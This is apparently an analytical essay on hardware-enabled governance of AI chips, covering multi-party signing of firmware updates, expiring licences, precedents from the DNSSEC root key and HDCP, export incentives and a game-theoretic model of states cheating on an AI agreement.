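Suppose the three approvers are the United States, China and a bloc of other states. All three sign an update that lowers the largest permitted training run from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵. If one signature is enough to extend the old rules, the United States could secretly extend them and keep using them in a hidden data centre. The chips there could not detect that an update existed.

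| Signatures needed to extend the old rules | Who could secretly keep them | Who could force them to lapse |
|---|---|---|
| One | Any one bloc | Only all three together |
| Two | Any two blocs | Any two blocs |
| Three | Nobody, because all three would have to sign | Any one bloc |

If two signatures were required, any two blocs could threaten to let the rules lapse unless the third made concessions. If three were required, any one bloc could make that threat against the other two.

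If an action needs *k* of *n* signatures, any *n* − *k* + 1 parties can block it, because only *k* − 1 are left to sign. The number of parties needed to extend the rules and the number needed to force a lapse therefore add up to *n* + 1. Raising the threshold by one means that a secret extension takes one more party and blackmail takes one fewer. With seven approvers, the threshold could be set at four, so that either abuse would take four of them. If the United States and China were the only approvers, either country could extend the rules alone or force a lapse alone, depending on the threshold.

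The same formula applies to votes on new rules. Aarne and Petrie write that a state can block new rules if it has *n* − *k* votes, but it needs one more than that. If a rule needs 67 votes out of 100, a state with 33 can't block it, because the others have the 67 they need. A government would have to negotiate for 34 votes to have a veto.

Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand a veto in any voting system. Without one, other states could slow down a type of chip that mainly one state uses, or pressure a leading state to share its technology. An argument against vetoes is that without them, a supermajority could restrain a state that was becoming too powerful. States might accept this if none of them knew which state would be restrained.

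Some governments might even want each approver to be able to force a lapse, so that AI development could continue only with every major power's consent. This would be easier to accept if a lapse stopped only research chips and not the chips that hospitals and companies rely on.

### Keeping every chip on the same rules

Attestation can reveal many secret extensions if a protected counter stops owners from going back to older firmware. China could then ask the United States to show that all its registered chips were following the new limit. But a state could claim that some chips had gone missing in transit when it had moved them to a secret site. It could also install the update late and keep using the old rules after its rivals had given them up. A short deadline for attesting to the new version would limit that advantage to registered chips the state had not yet updated.

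Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor that numbers or dates everything it signs and would not sign two conflicting updates or extensions. They leave the details for further research. One difficulty is that an approver could copy the key before putting it in the processor, so rivals would have to watch the processor generate the key. Backups are another problem, because a spare processor with the same key would need a record of what the first one had signed.

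An approver can prove that it signed something by showing the signature, but proving that it did not sign something is much harder. Petrie and Aarne think this would probably take evidence from every device that held the key. Web browsers deal with a similar problem by rejecting website certificates that do not appear in public logs. Chips could require a receipt from such a log before accepting an extension, but whoever ran the log could then block extensions by withholding receipts.

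### Protecting some uses permanently

The members could reduce the harm from a lapse by giving chips a baseline ruleset, a limited set of computations that a chip always permits, even after its current rules expire. Petrie and colleagues describe two ways to define it. Chips could run anything after confirming that they belong to a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside. Larger clusters could run specific workloads signed as safe by the authorities, such as an approved model with its safeguards in place. If the authorities approved most popular models this way, most chips running models for users would not need a current licence.

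A baseline would make losing a vote less dangerous, so states might accept a k-of-n rule without demanding a veto. Aarne and Petrie still doubt that a major state would let others bar it from frontier research indefinitely. The permitted cluster size would also be hard to choose. If it were too large, the other rules would achieve little, and if it were too small, a lapse would be almost a complete shutdown.

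Mistakes in the baseline would be hard to correct, because the members could not force owners to replace it. A loophole could last as long as the chips did, and so could the approval of a model that later turned out to help people make weapons.

The members could also try to forbid certain future rules, such as a requirement for chips to report to the authorities without their owners' consent. The firmware would need a permanent bottom layer that rejected any update containing a forbidden rule. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably infeasible for early versions. Engineers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" and "phoning home" exactly, and write the permanent layer correctly the first time. Fairness is even harder to define, because a limit on chips with a certain amount of memory might affect only one country without naming it. The parties in charge might also prefer not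 to limit their own power.

A system whose rules could only be loosened would be easier to build. The members could make updates optional, and chip owners would install only those that gave them more freedom. However, owners could also refuse security fixes, and the members could not tighten the rules if they discovered a new danger.

Aarne and Petrie can imagine this working after a serious AI accident. Developers would pause frontier research, and new chips would at first run only approved models in particular data centres. The members would then permit more as they learned what was safe. But better algorithms might later make a permitted computation dangerous, and the members could not withdraw their permission.

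### Passing control from a few parties to many

The founders may need to make chips before they agree on everyone who will approve updates. Dalrymple (2025), in *flexHEG*, a talk on the concept that became the ARIA study, proposes that chips should have "a quorum to change the quorum". The first chips might accept updates signed by the United States alone. An American update could later add Japan and the Netherlands as approvers without replacing any hardware, and all three could then add China in the same way.

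Having one keyholder at first and adding others later would suit a body that starts small, but nothing would force the first keyholder to share control. The US government, for example, was slow to give up its authority over ICANN. It could make a firmer promise to share control of chips by shipping them with firmware that adds other approvers on a fixed date. China would still want evidence that no earlier update had left a hidden signer, so its engineers would need to examine the full firmware before China joined.

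The same procedure could also concentrate power. If 67 of 100 votes were enough to change the list of approvers, the holders of those 67 votes could remove everyone else from it. The chips could require a party's own signature before removing that party, but a state that had collapsed or left the agreement might then keep its veto indefinitely.

Dalrymple also wants rules that can be updated about every ten minutes, so governments could respond to an AI emergency. Under a three-month expiry, an owner could ignore a new rule for up to three months. But an owner can always block an incoming message, so fast updates would work against an unwilling owner only if chips stopped when no update arrived. A short failure in the signing system could then halt data centres around the world. Governments would also have no time to deliberate, so a few officials or an automated system would have to control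 the keys.

### The internet's root key

Two older systems show how organisations manage keys that many others depend on. When a computer looks up a website's address, it can check a chain of signatures that leads back to a single root key for the domain name system. IANA, the part of ICANN that manages this key, keeps the private half in tamper-responsive devices at two secure sites in the United States.

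IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) allows staff to activate a device only with the credentials of three of seven outside experts. These experts must come from separate organisations and have no affiliation with ICANN, the ICANN subsidiary that operates the key, or Verisign, which publishes the top-level list of names. Other outsiders hold seven shares of the key that protects the backups, and any five shares can restore it. Each holder must prove once a year that they still have their share.

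At a signing ceremony, the experts bring keys to the safe deposit boxes that hold the credentials. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, they also act as witnesses and report to the internet community. The PIN on every smartcard is 11223344, so the protection comes from the boxes and the witnesses. IANA's *DNSSEC Information* provides the scripts, logs and independent audits, and listed the 62nd ceremony for August 2026.

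The root key's signatures also expire, each after at most 21 days, and staff normally prepare them no more than 180 days ahead. If the ceremonies stopped, the signatures would run out within about six months, and computers that check them would start rejecting answers throughout the naming system. ICANN's staff could cause this by refusing to sign, much as approvers could shut down chips by refusing to extend their rules.

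But the outside experts cannot stop ICANN from signing. If they are unavailable and time is short, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) tells staff to film themselves drilling open the boxes and go ahead. If neither site is accessible, staff can generate a temporary key elsewhere. These fallbacks are sensible for a service that billions of people use. During the pandemic in April 2020, some experts posted their keys to ICANN and watched online while staff signed nine months' worth of records.

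The three-of-seven rule therefore protects the root key much better against a dishonest employee than against ICANN as a whole. According to IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020), the operator uses ICANN's facilities, property and staff. If a chip body copied this arrangement, a Chinese expert might hold a key to a box in an American building, but the building's owner could open the box without that key.

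In 2008 the US government considered dividing the root key among several organisations, with some or all of them needed to sign. This arrangement, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, would suit a chip body better than the one adopted, in which a single operator controls the key. Control by one operator has worked partly because the policy restricts the key to signing one short list of other keys, and anyone can check the result. Network operators could also set their computers to trust a different key if they lost faith in ICANN. A chip's owner could not switch keys, and a firmware signature could change almost anything about how a guarantee processor behaves.

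### Revoking keys for copy-protected video

A system called HDCP encrypts video as it travels from a player to a screen. Each licensed device needs secret keys from Digital Content Protection, a subsidiary of Intel. If the company revokes a screen's keys, film distributors include notice of this with their content, and players can then refuse to send protected video to the screen. When a player and a screen fail to authenticate each other, the screen will probably stay black, according to EBU, an association of broadcasters.

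Digital Content Protection's *HDCP License Agreement* (2024) allows the company to revoke keys only if they have been cloned, leaked, lost or stolen, or if a court or government authority orders it to. The company cannot revoke keys merely because a manufacturer has broken the licence.

A manufacturer gets at least 15 business days' notice of a revocation and can object under oath. If it does, the company must normally wait for an arbitrator's decision, and whoever wants the revocation has to prove the case. This takes about four months if each side uses all the time allowed. A court can order an earlier revocation if waiting would cause serious harm.

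A body that could disable AI chips should copy these limits. It would also have to keep renewing a chip's licence during an appeal. Otherwise, a three-month licence could run out before a four-month case ended, and the body could disable the chip by waiting.

The agreement's compensation terms would be a poor model. If a court orders an early revocation and the arbitrator later finds it unjustified, the company can either restore the keys or pay up to $25 per device. Its total payment cannot exceed the manufacturer's annual fee of $15,000, which would cover 600 devices. The agreement gives someone who has bought one of the screens no right to object. The owner of a $30,000 AI chip would lose far more from a wrongful shutdown and should be able to appeal directly.

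The agreement also names the US National Security Agency among the authorities that can require a revocation. An arbitrator may decide only whether one of the listed grounds applies, so apparently could not consider whether the agency had a good reason. Law Insider's *AACS Key Expiration Sample Clauses* reproduces a similar clause from AACS, which protects films on high-definition discs. If American intelligence officials can disable keys that protect films, foreign governments will expect them to want the same power over AI chips.

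AACS has broader ownership than HDCP. AACS LA (2006) lists eight companies behind it, including Disney, Warner Bros., Intel, Sony and Toshiba. Film studios and device makers both had a part in the system, but the people who bought the players did not.

HDCP's security failed because the original version derived every device's keys from one master key. In *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System*, Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues showed that an attacker with a suitable set of 40 device key pairs could work out the master key. It leaked in 2010. Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* explains that the system relies on a handshake in which each device checks that the other has a licence. With the master key, anyone could create new keys that passed this check, so revoking old ones no longer achieved much. AI chips should instead generate their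 own keys internally, and no approver should hold a key that can replace all the others.

AACS also shows how expiry can work. According to Law Insider's *Proactive Renewal definition*, some players share a set of keys, and if their makers don't replace the keys before they expire, the players will stop playing protected discs. After hackers extracted keys from the program WinDVD in 2007, its users had to install an update to keep watching protected films. A late update can still restore a player, according to Law Insider's *Shared Keys*. AI chips should be equally easy to restore, because an owner might miss a deadline through a shipping delay or a mistake.

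### Switching off individual chips

The members might also want to disable particular chips, such as those stolen by smugglers. A stop command would be unreliable because the thief could block it. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only dependable off-switch is a licence that expires unless renewed. The licence must expire on a set date, because if the chip counted only its working hours, an owner could leave it idle and save the hours for later.

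If a chip works only near an approved landmark server, the server's operator could also disable it by ignoring its requests. Anonymous requests would make it harder to single out one chip, though the operator could refuse to answer any anonymous requests. Letting chips use servers in several countries would give owners more protection. The circuit that destroys a chip after tampering would have to be separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

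Suppose five governments could issue licences. If a chip needed a licence from only one of them, it would stop working only if all five refused. If it needed licences from all five, any one government could shut it down. Requiring only one licence would protect owners well, but a government could keep licensing a company that was breaking the agreement with that government's approval. Such licences would therefore work better against thieves and smugglers than against states.

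Licences that need renewing could also help when chips go missing. If a government reported that 5,000 chips had disappeared, the others might suspect that it had hidden them. The government could reassure the others by proving that nobody had renewed the chips' licences. But this would again require proof that a government had not secretly signed a renewal.

### The danger of abuse

Critics can reasonably object that nobody should have these powers. Once chips can block certain work, changing what they block requires only enough signatures. Governments might begin by blocking models that help people make biological weapons, then use the same system to block models that discuss a banned religion or a massacre. They would not all need the same aim, since one government could approve another's censorship in return for support for its own. If every new advanced chip contained the same guarantee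 processor, users could not avoid the restrictions by switching cloud companies.

A majority could also use the rules against a minority. It might slow the chips a rival relies on, or demand access to that rival's models before approving another update. Chips remain in use for years, so a country could be bound by rules that an earlier government accepted under different conditions.

The power to shut chips down would be useful as a threat even if nobody used it. During a trade dispute, an approver could delay its signature until a few days before the rules expired. A country whose banks, hospitals and armed forces relied on AI would probably make concessions before the deadline. The chips would keep running, so outsiders might not learn of the threat.

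Requiring unanimous approval for new rules would protect each state from rules imposed by the others, but not citizens from rules that all the governments supported. Those citizens might have no vote in the body or, in some countries, at home. Unanimity would also let any approver block an urgent repair. If extensions needed unanimous approval too, any approver could still use the threat of a shutdown as leverage.

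A baseline ruleset would help individuals more, because no later rule could stop small clusters from running whatever their owners chose. Governments therefore could not censor small models on every chip. But the ruleset would not protect the largest models, which might be the ones most people used. The authorities would also choose which larger models to approve permanently, giving them another opportunity for censorship.

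The strongest reply is to use the chips for verification but not enforcement, so owners could still withhold a report. Petrie and colleagues think this approach, without forced updates, is probably the best way to preserve the privacy the original concept promised. Approvers would still have to sign the firmware jointly, because a dishonest update could falsify reports or leak secrets. But the rules would not expire, so nobody could stop a chip by withholding a signature.

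A government could still punish people who refused to report. Aarne and Petrie reply that information technology already makes surveillance easy for a determined state. Their reply is less reassuring in a democracy, where the cost and inconvenience of surveillance can discourage officials from expanding it. Verification also cannot stop a terrorist group that is willing to be caught.

Binding commitments would add some enforcement without giving outsiders the power to write new rules. An owner would choose a rule, lock its chips to it for a fixed period and let others verify the lock. Two rivals could take turns committing a small share of their chips, so that neither took a large risk at once. They could also promise to renew each commitment well before it expired, so that a missed renewal would give the other side some warning. However, a government could pressure a company into a nominally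 voluntary commitment.

Aarne and Petrie argue that governments would adopt a system this powerful only if they thought AI might be as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and that they would then try to control AI even without such a system. A joint system could be more private and accountable than controls imposed by the United States alone. They propose limiting it to real threats to international security, keeping enforcement off personal devices and writing safeguards into national laws or constitutions. These limits would help, but "international security" can be interpreted broadly, and a frightened government could approve powers that remained long after the danger had passed.

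A firmer safeguard would be to build the guarantee processor without any circuit that could stop or slow the AI chip. Updates to the processor could then never add enforcement. The members would also have to control the AI chip's own firmware, because the chip's maker could otherwise use it to restrict the chip. The disadvantage is that if the members later decided they needed enforcement, they would have to build it into new chips and wait years for those to replace the old ones.

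## Persuading firms and states to join and stay

Leaving out the stop circuit would make a guarantee processor safer for its owner, but chip makers would still need a reason to build it and governments a reason to keep using it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the main obstacle to governing AI through hardware is adoption rather than technical feasibility. That understates the remaining engineering work, because Ansari judges that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are still at the research stage. But even a finished design would be useless if Nvidia, AMD and TSMC declined to make it.

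### Easier export licences

Governments that control chip exports can reward companies that adopt verification features with access to foreign customers. In December 2024 CNAS proposed that the US Commerce Department presume approval for chips with secure location verification and presume denial for chips without it. The rule would apply to sales in countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, where US officials worry about smuggling to China. The department could later add conditions, such as a limit on how many chips a customer can link at high speed.

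The department had already asked in October 2023 for ideas on exempting chips whose hardware limits the training of dangerous models. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, proposes a variant that would give companies an extra export allowance for chips with a "High Security" certificate. Exporters would report regularly on whether the chips still met the terms, and the requirements would take effect in stages because some features need years of research.

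Suppose a company sells a million chips a year at $30,000 each, including 100,000 to countries where export approval depends on the feature. If the feature adds $1,500 per chip, equipping those exports costs $150 million and protects $3 billion in sales. Equipping all million would cost $1.5 billion. The company would probably add the feature only to those exports, unless making two versions cost more than it saved. An agreement between rivals needs the feature in domestic chips too, so export licences alone would not be enough.

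The reward also loses its value when a government relaxes the rules for everyone. In January 2026, new US licensing terms made it possible again for Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes that month's developments as mixed signals about US goals. A company that had spent two years on new features to earn easier licences would gain little if chips without those features became exportable anyway. A joint body could make the reward more dependable by having several governments promise certified chips the same treatment for a fixed number of years.

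Location checks could also save companies money. Nvidia has reportedly cut its list of authorised customers in Asia, sent out field inspectors and telephoned buyers to check that their businesses were genuine (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*). A signed location report could replace some of that work, and O'Gara and colleagues expect it to make compliance less burdensome for chip owners too.

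### Sales conditions and public orders

Governments can also set conditions on individual sales. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. A buyer waiting for that many chips has a strong reason to accept a contract that requires a verification feature.

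However, each deal may come with different terms. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that chip makers would prefer one multilateral standard to several sets of requirements, and compares such a standard to the aviation standards that nearly 200 countries have adopted. The preference is plausible, but the comparison makes the case for chips look stronger than it is. An airline has to meet other countries' standards to get permission to land there, whereas a chip can stay in one building for as long as it is used.

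Public procurement rules would cover chips that never cross a border. In 2007 the US Defense Department began requiring a Trusted Platform Module in its new computers where one was available, which gave manufacturers a large customer for it. But in many computers the module stayed switched off for years. A government buying AI chips should therefore require working verification reports as well as the hardware. Governments also rent much of their computing, so the same condition should cover the cloud services they use.

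Procurement may be the only one of these incentives that works as well in China as in the United States. Huawei does not need a US licence to sell to Chinese customers, but the Chinese government already tells state-funded data centres which chips to buy. It could also require those chips to have the agreed feature.

### What customers would pay for

Private customers may pay for some of the hardware that verification needs for their own reasons. CNAS reports that leading AI developers want stronger physical security and better confidential computing, which isolates data while a chip processes it. The enclosures and keys that protect their models from theft could also support attestation.

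If customers paid 1 per cent more for this protection, sales of a million $30,000 chips a year would bring in an extra $300 million. But a developer worried about theft doesn't need to prove anything to a foreign government, so it might pay for the enclosure and turn off the reports. Demand for security could therefore finance much of the hardware, but governments would still have to create demand for verification.

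Sharing the development costs would help smaller chip makers most. Suppose a trusted guarantee processor costs $200 million to design and test. Five companies working separately would spend $1 billion in total and give inspectors five designs to examine. If they shared one design, each would pay $40 million. Companies that paid nothing could copy the design if it were open, but that would help if the aim was to get it into every chip.

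Funding so far has been much smaller. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees in 2024, enough to buy about 137 chips at $30,000 each. Funders announced a further $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for hardware-enabled mechanisms more broadly. CNAS wants public research agencies, including DARPA in the United States and ARIA in Britain, to support the riskier work that companies are unlikely to finance alone.

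### Would buyers switch to chips without the features?

Chip makers can object that verification features would drive customers to their competitors. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that the features could add heat, delay or power use, and that foreign suppliers could present their chips as more neutral. It cites Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which have reconsidered or abandoned purchases of the American F-35 fighter, partly because they worried that the US could control the aircraft through its software.

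The main alternative would be Chinese chips, which are still hard to obtain in the quantity and quality that large developers want. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) cites reports that export controls left Chinese chip makers short of equipment and limited their output of usable chips. Huawei's September 2025 roadmap put the Ascend chips due in 2026 at about one quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, compared with about 4.5 quadrillion for Nvidia's B300. Huawei can make up part of the difference by linking more chips together, but this uses more electricity.

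Chinese supply also depends on companies outside Huawei's control. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, only three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and none is Chinese.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that Chinese buyers still want Nvidia's chips. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that smuggled chips reached a company owned by the Chinese government, which has been promoting domestic chips. This case suggests that Chinese chips were not yet an adequate substitute for every large buyer, but one case cannot show how large the demand for Nvidia's chips is. Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", and buyers of smuggled chips are the customers a location check would be most likely to drive away.

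Jensen Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's advanced chip market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. US export controls and Chinese instructions to buy elsewhere explain most of that fall, so it is weak evidence of how customers who were free to choose would react to a verification feature.

The objection will probably grow stronger, because new features take years to reach most data centres, and by then Chinese manufacturers may have more chips to sell in Asia, Africa and the Gulf. Buyers are more likely to switch suppliers over a chip that someone else can shut down than over one that signs a report the buyer can withhold. The best protection would be to bring Chinese chip makers into the standard early, because buyers cannot avoid a feature by switching suppliers if every supplier includes it.

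### When a state gains by cheating

A government that breaks an AI agreement may hope to dominate its rival, so licences and purchase orders will matter less to it. Aarne and Petrie model two blocs that have already joined an agreement and can each keep to it or secretly break it. Once one bloc discovers the other's cheating, it drops its own restraint, and both race until one wins or a catastrophe harms them both.

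Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc. Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe, such as a major war or the loss of control over an AI system. Winning is worth *U*. The race ends in catastrophe with probability *P*. If it does not, the bloc that cheated first wins with probability *q*. Cheating therefore brings a reward of *U* with probability (1 − *P*)*q*, and cooperation holds if

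*U*(1 − *P*)*q* < 1.

In Aarne and Petrie's example, *U* is 1.5 and *P* is 0.1. Cheating is then worthwhile only if *q* is above 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or about 0.74. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the threshold falls to 0.56.

| Value of winning (*U*) | Limit on *q* if *P* = 0.1 | Limit on *q* if *P* = 0.2 | Limit on *q* if *P* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
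| 3 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

Fast detection brings *q* close to 0.5, because the other bloc joins the race before the cheater has built a lead, but it cannot bring *q* much lower. If both governments valued winning at 3, cheating would be attractive at every risk level in the table, even if inspectors noticed it the same day.

Aarne and Petrie base their value for *P* partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5 per cent. They raise this to 10 per cent because an uncontrolled race would be riskier and could also lead to smaller catastrophes. Their value for *U* is a compromise. *U* would be between 2 and 10 if states valued extra territory and resources in proportion to the amount gained, and close to 1 if they mostly wanted to keep what they had. The result depends heavily on the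 figure a government would act on in a crisis, which cannot be learned from a survey.

They write that cooperation is stable at every value of *q* when *P* is greater than 1/*U*, but the correct threshold is 1 − 1/*U*. A bloc certain to win the race would value cheating at *U*(1 − *P*), which is less than 1 only when *P* is above that threshold. At *U* = 1.5, cooperation is therefore stable once *P* exceeds one-third, rather than two-thirds. At *U* = 4, *P* must exceed three-quarters, rather than one-quarter. The error is more dangerous in the second case, because someone using the printed threshold could judge an agreement stable when a likely winner had a strong incentive to break it. Their main text also describes the example as *U* ≥ 1.5, when the argument requires *U* ≤ 1.5.

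### Suspicion and the value of defeat

Even below the limit, each bloc has to guess what the other will do. Suppose *q* is 0.7 and the other values match Aarne and Petrie's example. If one bloc keeps the agreement, the other gets 1 by keeping it too and 0.945 by cheating. If one bloc cheats and the other waits, the one that waits has a 30 per cent chance of winning any race that avoids catastrophe, which is worth 0.405. Cheating at the same time would give it an even chance, which is worth 0.675.

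The government would then do better by cheating if it saw more than about a 17 per cent chance that its rival would cheat. If better detection lowered *q* to 0.6, that threshold would rise to about 58 per cent. Members should therefore aim for a *q* well below the limit, because a rumour of cheating could bring down an agreement that barely satisfies the formula.

The model also treats defeat as no better than catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that this is probably unrealistic, since states would rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If losing the race is worth *L*, the value of cheating becomes (1 − *P*)(*qU* + (1 − *q*)*L*). With *L* at 0.3 and *P* at 0.1, the limit on *q* falls from 0.74 to 0.68 when winning is worth 1.5, and from 0.56 to 0.48 when it is worth 2. When winning is worth 2, a state would therefore prefer even an evenly matched race to the agreement.

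Aarne and Petrie say their basic conclusions would probably survive a more realistic model. That seems right for governments that want little more than security, but not for those that would value victory twice as much as the present balance of power. A ruler who expected to lose office after either defeat or catastrophe might see little difference between them, so the original assumption would be more accurate for that ruler than for the population.

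### Why the leader might stay out

A country that is already ahead has less reason to join. Aarne and Petrie suggest that, given plausible values, joining could still make sense for a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning. But it would not make sense at the values in their own example, which include a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. Staying out would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, compared with 1 for joining. With the other values unchanged, the leader would join only if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above about 17 per cent.

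The trailing country could offer concessions. Outside the agreement it has a 20 per cent chance of winning, worth 0.27, so it could concede a lot and still benefit. For example, the two could agree on terms worth 1.15 to the leader and 0.85 to the trailing country. The leader might keep a larger share of the permitted computing power, or receive better access to the trailing country's market.

The concessions would have to last as long as the leader's advantage did. If they ended while the leader could still expect to win, the leader would leave the agreement. If the other country caught up, it would want to renegotiate. A scheduled review of each side's share would be safer than a permanent bargain, although both governments would spend the months before the review trying to look stronger.

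### How much a cheater could hide

*q* depends largely on how much computing power a state could use before others noticed. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Three hidden sites of about 10 megawatts each would hold about 30,000 chips, which could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in a little over three months if the owner could link the sites efficiently.

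Ownership records are too incomplete to rule out such sites. The same paper cites research by Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to particular companies and attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the companies. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Most of these are probably in ordinary use, but 1 per cent of them would be more than 33,000 chips.

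A hidden site also becomes more useful each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds a year. On that estimate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later. Unless inspectors improved their methods, *q* would rise, and an initially stable agreement could become unstable even if its terms stayed the same.

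### Verification or enforcement

Aarne and Petrie prefer verification because it lets the other bloc join the race at once, whereas under enforcement that bloc would first have to unlock its chips. In the model, this makes *q* lower under verification. If *q* is 0.6 under verification and 0.85 under enforcement, with *U* = 1.5 and *P* = 0.1, cheating is worth 0.81 and 1.15 respectively.

That comparison assumes that the cheater can free many chips at once. If it had to open each enclosure by hand, it would build its lead slowly and risk discovery, and enforcement might keep *q* as low as verification would. A firmware flaw that unlocked every chip would be much worse. Nobody can rule out such a flaw in advance, so states may refuse enforcement even if they think a flaw is unlikely.

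Enforcement would be better than verification if a state could do decisive damage within hours of breaking the rules, because the other side would learn of the violation too late to prevent the damage. Aarne and Petrie consider this possible but did not think it especially plausible in 2025. The case for enforcement grows stronger as AI systems become able to do more in a day, so members should revisit the choice whenever they review the agreement.

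A collapse of the agreement would also lead to a more dangerous race under verification, because every member would still own large numbers of unrestricted chips and could start forbidden training immediately. Aarne and Petrie note that this could raise *P* and so make cheating less attractive. But the danger deters cheating only if leaders think about it before they act, and if deterrence fails, the more dangerous race follows. Chips that block a few kinds of training outright would reduce that danger.

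### Leaving the agreement

Major powers will insist on a right to leave. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty allowed withdrawal with six months' notice. The United States gave notice in February 2019, after accusing Russia for years of building a banned missile, and the treaty ended that August. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving with almost immediate effect, and it tested a nuclear device in 2006.

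A member of a chip agreement might similarly buy large numbers of chips on easy terms and then leave with them. Sales contracts could require inspections of those chips to continue after the buyer's country withdrew. The government might refuse the inspections, but it would then lose spare parts, firmware fixes and access to the next generation of chips. This threat would work against states that import chips, but much less well against the United States or, increasingly, China.

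The notice period for leaving should depend on whether the chips only verify compliance or also enforce the rules. If they only verify compliance, the other members can lift their own limits within days, so six months' notice would give them plenty of time to negotiate and prepare. The departing state should keep sending reports throughout that period. If the chips enforce the rules, the remaining members' chips would stay locked after one state had left, so the agreement should specify how those members' restrictions end.

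Members could also make leaving slow. Aarne and Petrie suggest spreading the chip supply chain across countries so that no bloc could make unrestricted chips alone. No country has a complete supply chain for frontier chips today, but China is trying to build one, and few governments would agree to stay dependent on a rival. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) add in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the location of shared equipment affects how states see the possibility of withdrawal. If the data centre that checked everyone's claims were in the United States, the US government could take it over as soon as the agreement ended, so a neutral country would be a safer location.

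### Penalties short of collapse

In the model, any detected cheating ends the agreement. Real members would face missing reports, refused inspections and secret research into breaking enclosures long before anyone found an illegal training run. If ending the agreement were the only penalty, they would probably ignore small breaches, and a cautious cheater could commit many of them. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that communities that successfully managed shared forests and fisheries for generations usually started with mild penalties and increased them for repeated or serious offences.

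| Breach | Response | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| A late report or a few missing chips | An extra inspection of the site | A corrected report or an explanation that inspectors accept |
| Refusal of an inspection | The state's companies lose easier export licences | Admission of the inspectors |
| A secret cluster | No new chips, and more frequent inspections across the country | Registration of the cluster and a fixed period without another breach |
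| A training run above the limit | Other members may exceed the limit by the same amount | A new limit that all members accept |

The penalty has to be larger when detection is uncertain. If inspectors catch one breach in four and a cheater who is caught keeps none of the gain, the penalty must exceed three times the gain for a cheater to expect a loss. The accused government should be able to respond to the evidence but not vote on the penalty.

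*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a much stricter draft treaty. Owners would have to power down any chips whose use inspectors could not verify, and inspectors would check that the chips stayed off. The treaty's Executive Council could also disable chips remotely. Powering down a disputed cluster for a few weeks would be a sensible precaution because owners can reverse it. Disabling chips remotely would bring back the danger of abuse, and so would withholding operating licences from users who refuse verification, as CNAS (2024) suggests.

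No committee could force the United States or China to accept a serious penalty. Each would hold back mainly because it knew the other could respond in kind. The last row of the table therefore lets other members match a breach instead of abandoning every limit at once. If one bloc trained a model with three times the permitted computing power, the other could do the same, which would remove the cheater's lead and keep *q* near 0.5. But the world would then have two dangerous models, so members should first be able to demand that the cheater lock its model away under joint supervision.

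### Recovering after a breach

Aarne and Petrie expect an agreement to survive a breach if the cheater has not gained too large an advantage. Rebuilding trust would be harder than restoring the balance, because people who discovered one secret data centre would look for others. They suggest that the cheater accept more intrusive inspections for a time.

South Africa did something similar after dismantling its small nuclear arsenal. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, disclosed the weapons programme in 1993 and offered inspectors broad access to sites and records. But it had already decided to give up the weapons, and the inspectors could measure the uranium. Even if a state surrendered the chips it had used to train a model illegally, it could not prove that it had deleted every copy of the model.

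Members would also need to distinguish cheating from honest failure. If a researcher found a flaw in every guarantee processor, each government might suspect the others of having already exploited it. A response would be very hard to negotiate during such a crisis, so governments could agree on one in advance, when doing so would take little effort. They could plan to send inspectors to the largest data centres within days and rely on cameras and power readings until the chips were fixed.

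### How long the hardware would take

Incentives have to start well before an agreement does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that adding a secure processor and enclosure to existing chips or servers would take one to three years, and that new chips with stronger security would take two to five years, including the time for them to become most of the world's stock. Harack and colleagues think that separate devices, such as ones on network cables, might take as little as several months of focused work.

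| Hardware | Estimated time | If work starts in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate monitoring devices outside the chip | Several months or more | Late 2027 at the earliest |
| Secure processor and enclosure added to existing chips or servers | One to three years | 2028 to 2030 |
| New chips with stronger security in most data centres | Two to five years | 2029 to 2032 |

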